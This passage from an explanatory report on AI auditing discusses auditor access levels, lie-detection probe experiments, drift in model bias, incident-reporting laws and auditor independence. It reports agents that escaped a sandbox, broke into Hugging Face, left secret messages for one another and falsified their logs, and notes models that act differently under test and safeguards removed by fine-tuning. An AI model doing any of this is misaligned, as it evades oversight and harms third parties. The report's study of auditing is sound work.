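| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Cost was a poor substitute for the complex health needs the programme was meant to address, though Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting it was a reasonable choice and common in the industry. Doctors did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

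The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the study on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

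A paired test would have missed the bias. The software did not use race, so changing a patient's race on the form would not have changed the score.

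## What auditors are allowed to see

Obermeyer and colleagues needed only scores and patient records to find the disparity in the health-care software. An auditor checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon may need to examine the model itself. Companies have different reasons for withholding data and withholding models, which is why much of the debate about audits concerns what auditors should be allowed to see.

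### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access, using some terms from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with a hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | She can send inputs and see outputs | Submit résumés and read the scores |
| Grey-box | She also sees some internal information | See the exact probability behind a rounded score |
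| White-box | She can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it | Trace how the model turns a job history into a score |
| Outside-the-box | She gets material about the model, such as code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Learn which past hires the developer trained it on |

The last kind is separate from the other three because a company could hand over all its documents and still not let an auditor query the model. It also covers help from the developer's staff and details of how people use the system after release, which an auditor might get from logs.

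Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her nothing. That is an exaggeration, but an employee can quickly tell her which few documents to read. An employee can also steer her away from relevant ones, so she needs some way to check what she hears.

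### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been limited to querying them, as far as the public knew. Since an auditor can't try every input, her results depend on her guesses about which ones matter. With only queries, she also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, she may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, which matters if someone later uses the model without the filter. A developer that knows her test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

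An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. In image-recognition software, for instance, she can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the pixels to cause a mistake, instead of trying changes at random. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals outsiders couldn't see, by first developing them on an open model.

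The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only ask the model questions might see only refusals, even if the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

Black-box tests are especially poor evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. By asking it questions, she can collect examples in which it doesn't. If she could inspect the model's internal calculations, she could check whether they represent users' politics at all. If they don't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are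 imperfect, so she might miss a representation that is there.

Access to documents and data also helps auditors. An auditor who sees the company's own test results knows what the company has already checked and can look elsewhere. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The usual objection is that an auditor might leak the model or the company's secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or having them write tests using a mock version of the model, with the company running those tests on the real one. They also point out that developers already trust employees whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But no one has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and fully secure, and some harmless-looking requests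 could let an auditor reconstruct part of the model. They therefore want a procedure in which a company can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, rate black-box access more highly. They call it the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. An auditor can repeat a query as often as she likes and use the same method on any kind of model, and the company runs less risk of a leak. They also say that black-box results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice.

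That last claim is too strong because it assumes that the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and reports the system's answers honestly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Krywko, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models' behaviour varied with whom they believed they were talking to, though only slightly on average.

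### An experiment with three audits

Casper and colleagues mostly collect evidence about individual techniques. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, instead repeated each of three audit tasks at several levels of access to see how much each level adds. They also varied the auditor's data and computing power.

Their simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to audit using the information a given level of access provides. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and the researchers revealed the target model's layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. "Data" meant the number of queries or conversations available to the auditor, and "compute" meant the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

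- **Fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this task and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.
- **False responses.** The probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small models. For each query they picked a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence, so that the false answer looked plausible.
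- **Lies.** The probe had to tell whether a chatbot's reply was a lie. It learned from up to 3,000 conversations with each of four language models, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. In these conversations a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions sometimes told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise got right.

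For the fairness gap, the researchers measured the average error of the estimate. For the other tasks they used AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Task | More access | More data | More compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smaller probes | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
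| False responses | Raised the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | Raised the AUROC by 0.13 with the first layer revealed, and by 0.01 or less with each later one | Raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Raised the AUROC by at most 0.035 |

Data and compute mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see but doesn't have enough of. An error of 0.05 is five percentage points, which would make an estimate nearly useless for the hiring tool, whose gap is seven points.

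Detecting false responses depended heavily on the level of access. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it was allowed. For example, if an auditor submits a woman's résumé and the developer returns the score of a similar man, the score looks normal, and the auditor can't tell from it whose résumé was scored. Access to the layer closest to the input helped noticeably here, presumably because that layer retains details that later layers discard.

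Access to one hidden layer was nearly enough to detect lies. With 3,000 conversations and no access to the hidden layers, the detectors scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000.

These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the detectors on kinds of lies that the detectors had not been trained on. In one, a model told a user who had stated a harmful purpose that it did not know the answer. In another, it said the opposite of what it normally said about itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the new kinds. More data usually made scores on the new kinds slightly worse, and for some lies so did more access. The detectors had probably learned to recognise a model following instructions to deceive, which is of little use when a model lies for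 another reason.

The fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 can leave a detector missing almost all lies when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and the auditor will tolerate false alarms on 1% of the honest ones, or 99 in total. If the detector's ratings of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 83 of the lies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about four at 0.67.

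The experiment supports Casper and colleagues on false responses and, with qualifications, on lies, but Cen and Alur on fairness. It does not test some of the best arguments for deeper access, because the probes could not fine-tune a model, attack it or read the developer's documents. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. The results are only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same information. For example, an auditor who suspected false responses could ask real applicants for their scores and compare them with what the developer reported.

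### Trading one kind of access for another

Goyal and colleagues think their results could help auditors negotiate access. If a company won't reveal a model's internals, an auditor can ask whether more data would be enough. For a hiring tool, an auditor who only wants to compare selection rates should choose 20,000 records of past decisions rather than the model's weights. For lie detection, she could ask for one hidden layer instead of the whole model, which would give her most of the benefit and require the company to reveal less. But if she suspects the developer is falsifying answers, she shouldn't accept extra queries as a substitute, because she couldn't trust those answers either.

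It is hard to know how much of one kind of access makes up for the lack of another. Goyal and colleagues could calculate this because they had every level of access and already knew the right answers, but a real auditor has neither. The trade-off also varied between models. Detectors that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an agreement that gives auditors enough access for one developer's model might give them too little for the other's. Extra data could make up for the missing layers on Mistral's model, but not on the others.

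A company can limit an auditor's data and compute as easily as it can limit access. The probes in the experiment were small enough to train cheaply, but an investigation of a large model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone, and the company under investigation may be paying for it.

### The investigation at OpenAI

That happened in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for the nonprofit tester METR, and the third worked for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail:

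- **Time.** The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, about such things as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
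- **Material.** The investigators got about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, a large collection of messages between agents, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.
- **Money.** METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
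- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public.

The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though it is more reassuring than OpenAI's would be.

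If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have rested on about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a record. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check when a company chooses what to give them.

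METR also acknowledges limits to its investigation. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

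There is reason to doubt how independent such an investigation can be, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident and OpenAI knows this. Goyal and colleagues cite the short visit, the agreed questions, the unavailable model and the right to redact as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

The choice of questions seems the most serious limitation. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that describing the incident as agents "going rogue" draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Most of the seven questions are also about the agents. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. An outside investigator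 would surely want to know why it took that long, but the agreement did not cover this, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account. That account also omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

As the victim, Hugging Face had its own records. It published a more technical report four weeks before OpenAI's, including lines of code and evidence from its systems, and OpenAI's agreement with METR gave it no right to redact Hugging Face's findings. Few people harmed by an AI system have such records; a rejected job applicant, for example, has an email and perhaps a web address.

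METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent. It is a good one for learning how AI agents behaved, since the investigators saw raw material that companies rarely show to outsiders and published their own doubts about it, but it is much weaker for holding a company to account, because the company decided which subjects to discuss. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. However, a company can also define for itself what such a promise means.

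### Testing without permission

An auditor who can't reach an agreement with a company can still test whatever it offers to the public. At best this gives her black-box access, and the terms of service may forbid even that. Many websites ban scraping and fake accounts, and AI companies commonly ban attempts to get around their safeguards, even though safety testers need to try this.

The US computer crime law that worried Sandvig and colleagues is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits using a computer without authorisation, and a website's owner could argue that the site's terms define what is authorised. Sandvig and several other researchers sued the government over this. In 2020 a federal judge ruled in their case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, that violating a website's terms does not by itself break the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later, in *Van Buren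 v. United States*, but left open whether a contract or policy could set the limits of authorised access.

A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close her account, which gives it a good deal of control over which of its faults researchers find. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

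In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test the company's models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing so. They regard the technical safe harbour as a precondition for wider participation, because earlier or deeper access is of little use to a researcher whose account might be suspended halfway through a study.

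Companies can reasonably object that an attacker could pose as a researcher. Universities or other trusted bodies could guard against this by vouching for researchers in advance, which would also give companies less control over who tests their systems. Longpre and colleagues criticise existing research programmes, in which companies select outside testers or give them free credits, for leaving that control with the company. A safe harbour would protect a tester who asks a chatbot dangerous questions, but it wouldn't let her see the weights, the training data or the logs.

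### Access as a legal right

European law gives some researchers a right to data that they can't collect for themselves. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It provides two routes:

- Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already publicly accessible on a platform, such as public posts, if they meet conditions on independence and data security.
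- "Vetted" researchers can request data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets them and sends the request to the platform. This route opened in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms.

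A platform can object to a request for non-public data if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It then has to propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides whether the alternative is good enough. This is still bargaining over access, much like the trades Goyal and colleagues have in mind, but someone other than the company makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the investigators had nobody to appeal to if the company refused a request.

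Enforcement of the first route has been slow. The European Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million under the Act in December 2025, too late for anyone who wanted to monitor X during the European Parliament elections of June 2024. X's terms of service prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping public data, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading "verified" badges and an inadequate public archive of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

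In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok, like X, had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable material. An auditor with such data may wrongly conclude that a platform has no problem, which is arguably worse for the public than an open refusal to share data.

Article 40 also leaves out most of the systems that make decisions about individuals. LinkedIn is large enough for the Act to cover it, so a vetted researcher could ask for data on how it recommends jobs if she connected her question to a systemic risk. She could not use Article 40 to get the scores that Eightfold's software gives applicants, because hiring software sold to employers is neither an online platform nor a search engine.

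## Monitoring systems that keep changing

Even an auditor with full access learns only how a system behaved during testing. Her findings can go out of date when the developer replaces the model, or changes how it runs while keeping its name. They can also go out of date when the model stays the same but its users or uses change.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of applicants with an unbroken job history and 20% of those with a gap. In January, 10% of the men and 20% of the women who apply have a gap, so the tool selects 38% of the men and 36% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The employer then starts advertising on a site for parents returning to work. By June, 70% of the women have a gap, and the tool selects 26% of them. The ratio has fallen to 0.68, although the software has not changed.

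The employer could notice this from its own records. A change in the model is harder to notice, because the developer makes it and may not announce it.

### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well the results of a language model audit still hold a year later. Each model, acting as a venture capital investor, received a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison the pitch stayed the same, and only the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and the other half named a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times.

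Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026, the last time with six different pitches. The models came from five companies, and the three rounds took 248,400 calls. By the second round, most of the original models had gone:

| Model tested in September 2025 | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | The host company, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 |
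| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same name, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027 |

On the original pitch, every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the preference varied a good deal. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave these founders an average of €16,950 more than the others. A year later, the difference was €12,966. The prompts were identical byte for byte, so they did not cause the change.

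That fall could still be chance. It is statistically significant if each of the thousands of calls is treated as separate evidence, but not under a stricter test that allows for the study having only 36 founder names. Facchini tracked nine effects of gender, origin and university, and taken together they did differ between the two years under the stricter test (p = 0.005).

The replacement models differed from the originals too:

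| Developer | Extra money for elite founders, original model | Extra money for elite founders, successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Of these four changes, only DeepSeek's is still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The new model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who repeated only last year's measurement of the sums invested would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, when it had mostly moved to the decision about whom to fund.

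### The bias persists and the evidence expires

Facchini argues that language models as a class favor elite universities, probably because developers train them on similar data, so the preference persists when one model replaces another. An audit result applies to the model tested, as it was on the date of the test. A company that buys access to a model therefore has to account for its decisions with evidence about a model it doesn't control and may no longer be using. A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because it decides when the model changes.

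Developers give little warning of changes. In the policies Facchini examined, the notice period for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. Mistral and OpenAI both promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's replies indicated the switch. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

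The claim that bias persists rests on one task and mainly on one form of bias, a preference for degrees from elite universities. Such a degree is not a legally protected trait, and an investor might defend preferring it. Other effects look less durable. GPT-4.1's preference for French names over white American ones was clear in 2025 and had vanished by 2026, although this change also fails the stricter test. But the preference for women founders appeared in every run of the original pitch. So the study gives good reason to expect some biases to outlast a model, but not to assume that any particular one will. Facchini also formed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds can't count as an independent test of it. For three of the four developers, the comparison between old and new models can't separate the effect of replacing the model from that of a year's delay.

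A regulator that uses a numerical limit such as the four-fifths rule needs to know the size of a bias, even if its direction is stable. Facchini proposes that a new audit should take place when the model changes, rather than on a fixed date. A retirement notice or a redirect to another model would count. Developers would have to announce such changes, and every reply would be labelled with the version of the model that produced it.

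Auditing a system whenever it changes seems better than auditing it once a year, but it depends on somebody knowing about the change. OpenAI acknowledges that changes to its infrastructure, a few times a year, can alter the output of the same model, but it doesn't say when they happen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders noticeably more in October 2026 than it had five weeks earlier, and Facchini found no document that explains why. Deployers could catch some of these changes by submitting the same invented applications every month, which costs far less than a full audit.

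### How monitoring works

Those monthly tests would be one part of a monitoring system. The other usual parts have different operators and different blind spots.

| Method | Who usually runs it | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and model versions | Developer or deployer | Anything nobody decided to record |
| Samples of logged cases, for people or software to review | Developer or deployer | Rare harms, and harms a reviewer can't recognise from one case |
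| Thresholds that set off an alarm | Deployer | Changes in anything the alarm doesn't measure |
| Complaints | Deployer, regulator or ombudsman | People who don't know a system affected them |
| Incident reports | Developer, to an authority | Events the developer hasn't noticed or needn't report |
| Panels of volunteers who share what they see | Researchers or journalists | People who don't volunteer, and systems that show users nothing |

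Logs come first because most of the other methods draw on them, and even a small omission can leave later questions unanswerable. In 2025, for example, the software that made Facchini's calls did not store which model had answered, so nobody can now rule out that OpenAI was already serving a different model under the GPT-4.1 name.

Random sampling turns up few examples of a rare harm. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million conversations, a reviewer who reads 10,000 conversations at random will find about one. If software picks out suspicious conversations for her to read first, she will find more of the harms that the software looks for. But she can't use those conversations to estimate how common harm is overall, so she also needs a random sample.

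A threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose a tool selects 30% of each of two groups, and the employer sets an alarm for any month in which the impact ratio drops below 0.8. With 100 applicants per group each month, chance alone will set off the alarm three or four times a year, and staff will probably learn to ignore it. With 500 per group, a false alarm will occur about once every four years. Facchini dealt with the same problem by repeating the test of GPT-4.1 after five weeks. The change in the French-name effect over the year was about four times the change over those five weeks. The change in the effect for women was no bigger than the five-week change, so it may be ordinary variation.

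Volunteer panels are the only method on the list that doesn't need the company's help, but a company can still obstruct a panel, as Facebook did by disabling researchers' accounts. A panel of job applicants could share their rejection emails but not their scores.

Companies could also keep a log of incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or faking results. METR wants companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The log would show whether an incident was isolated or one of many, which an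 outsider can't tell from a single report.

### What an outsider can check in a usage study

Developers also publish studies of how people use their products, with the help of tools such as Anthropic's Clio. These studies cover far more people than any volunteer panel could and can reveal uses that nobody tested before release.

An outsider can check whether the categories make sense, whether the percentages add up and whether the developer explains how it drew the sample. If the developer publishes the instructions it gave its classifying software, she can run them on a public set of conversations and see how often she disagrees with the labels. She can't check whether the sample is random or what the developer left out. The omissions probably include business customers, as they did in Writer's disclosures.

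Classification errors matter most for rare uses. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are about suicide. The software recognises 90% of these but also wrongly labels 0.4% of all other conversations. The study will then report a share of about 0.49%, nearly five times the true figure. If the developer publishes both error rates, a reader can correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

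= (0.0049 − 0.004) / (0.9 − 0.004)

≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Without the classifier's error rates, a reader of a usage study can't tell whether a problem is common or the classifier is inaccurate. The developer also chooses what to study and when to publish, so a usage study is a poor substitute for a duty to report specific events.

### When companies must report

California and New York have passed laws that impose such duties on frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act has one for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools.

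| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
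| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 15 days after the company becomes aware |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, on the same condition | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment postponed the European duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026.

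Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm, where catastrophic means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
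- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Discrimination is not on the list, so a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not trigger a report in California or New York. It could in the EU, if the rejections broke equality law.

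A Californian report also contains little detail. A developer must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, though the state must begin publishing annual anonymised reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public.

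### Why California did not require a report from OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did not trigger California's law. At a hearing in August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Three of the four categories require actual harm on a scale that this incident didn't reach, so only the fourth, on deception, could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the incident's exclusion partly to the exception for tests, but the statute's wording makes that doubtful. The exception covers only a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

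Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the conditions one by one and conclude that the law's coverage is unclear. They think the incident arguably falls outside the exception for tests. They are less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local has since reported that METR's investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs.

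The hardest condition to meet is the last, that the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths. Agents that can break out of a test and into another company's systems are arguably a fairly good sign of increased risk, but a developer would have to settle that question before deciding whether to report, often before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to supply the facts needed for that judgement. They would require reports of unexpected events and security failures even when nobody has been hurt.

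A mandatory report might not have told the public much, because it would have gone to a state office and needed only a few lines. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all published far more voluntarily. But when reporting is voluntary, nobody knows how many similar events other companies have not disclosed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

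### Incidents that go unnoticed at first

Another weakness of reporting deadlines is that they start only when the developer learns of the event or has reason to believe it happened. The Decoder reports that by the time OpenAI realised its own models had attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

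OpenAI may have missed earlier warnings too. According to Mission Local, it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it let METR's team investigate only the period starting on 26 June. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told the news site that OpenAI seemed to have carried on as usual despite warning signs. OpenAI did not respond to the site's request for comment. In September, Reuters linked the company to a separate, previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

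Some victims could not raise the alarm themselves. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, the agent sends a false tip to a police website, and the company takes two months to notice. The police would have no obvious reason to suspect that the tip came from an AI test, and if it was convincing, they might investigate an innocent person.

If the tip injured nobody, California's law would almost certainly not require a report. Even a broader law with a 15-day deadline would shorten only the time between discovery and notification. To discover such incidents sooner, a company has to check what its agents do on other people's websites during a test or soon afterwards.

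## Independent auditors and compulsory audits

A company that tests its own AI agents decides how thoroughly to look for problems. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace them. Governments have begun to pass laws requiring outside audits, but most of these laws leave the company to choose and pay the auditor.

### Who chooses and pays

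Payment can affect an audit's result even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose five honest firms, using slightly different methods to test a hiring tool, would get impact ratios of 0.72, 0.76, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.85. An employer who asks each firm to describe its method before hiring one can guess which will get the highest ratio. If the employer hires that firm, the published ratio will be 0.85, although the average of the five is 0.79. The firms with stricter methods lose the work, so they have a reason to relax those methods.

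Some of the best evidence on independent auditing comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

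Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants in that group cut their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. It is also easier to repeat a measurement on a chimney than on an AI model that the developer may have since replaced. Still, there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would be immune to the same pressure.

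AI auditing also lacks the agreed limits that pollution auditors work with. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people from the field and interviewed ten of its leaders. They found no widely used standards, so it is hard to check what a company means when it says its product has been audited. They recommend compulsory independent audits against defined standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. People who audit for a living might be expected to favour laws that require audits, so their support is weak evidence that such laws work, although they know the obstacles well.

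Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, looked at how regulators of finance, pollution and health care organise audits, and drew on the Gujarat experiment. Three of their ideas would change who audits AI systems and what they look at:

- **Accreditation.** An oversight board would decide who is qualified to audit and could discipline those who do it badly.
- **Assigned auditors.** Someone other than the audited company would choose the auditor, which removes the reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired again.
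- **A national incident system.** People would report harms to one place, and auditors would use the reports to decide which systems to examine.

The third idea matters because a company that sets the scope of an audit can leave out problems it already knows about. If 200 applicants reported that a video interview tool had failed to understand their accents, an auditor would have a reason to test accents whether or not the developer suggested it.

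An accreditation board that approved only established firms could shut out the journalists and academics who audit without a contract and have found many of the best-known faults. One solution is to require accreditation only of auditors who want a company's confidential material, and to let anyone test what the public can already use.

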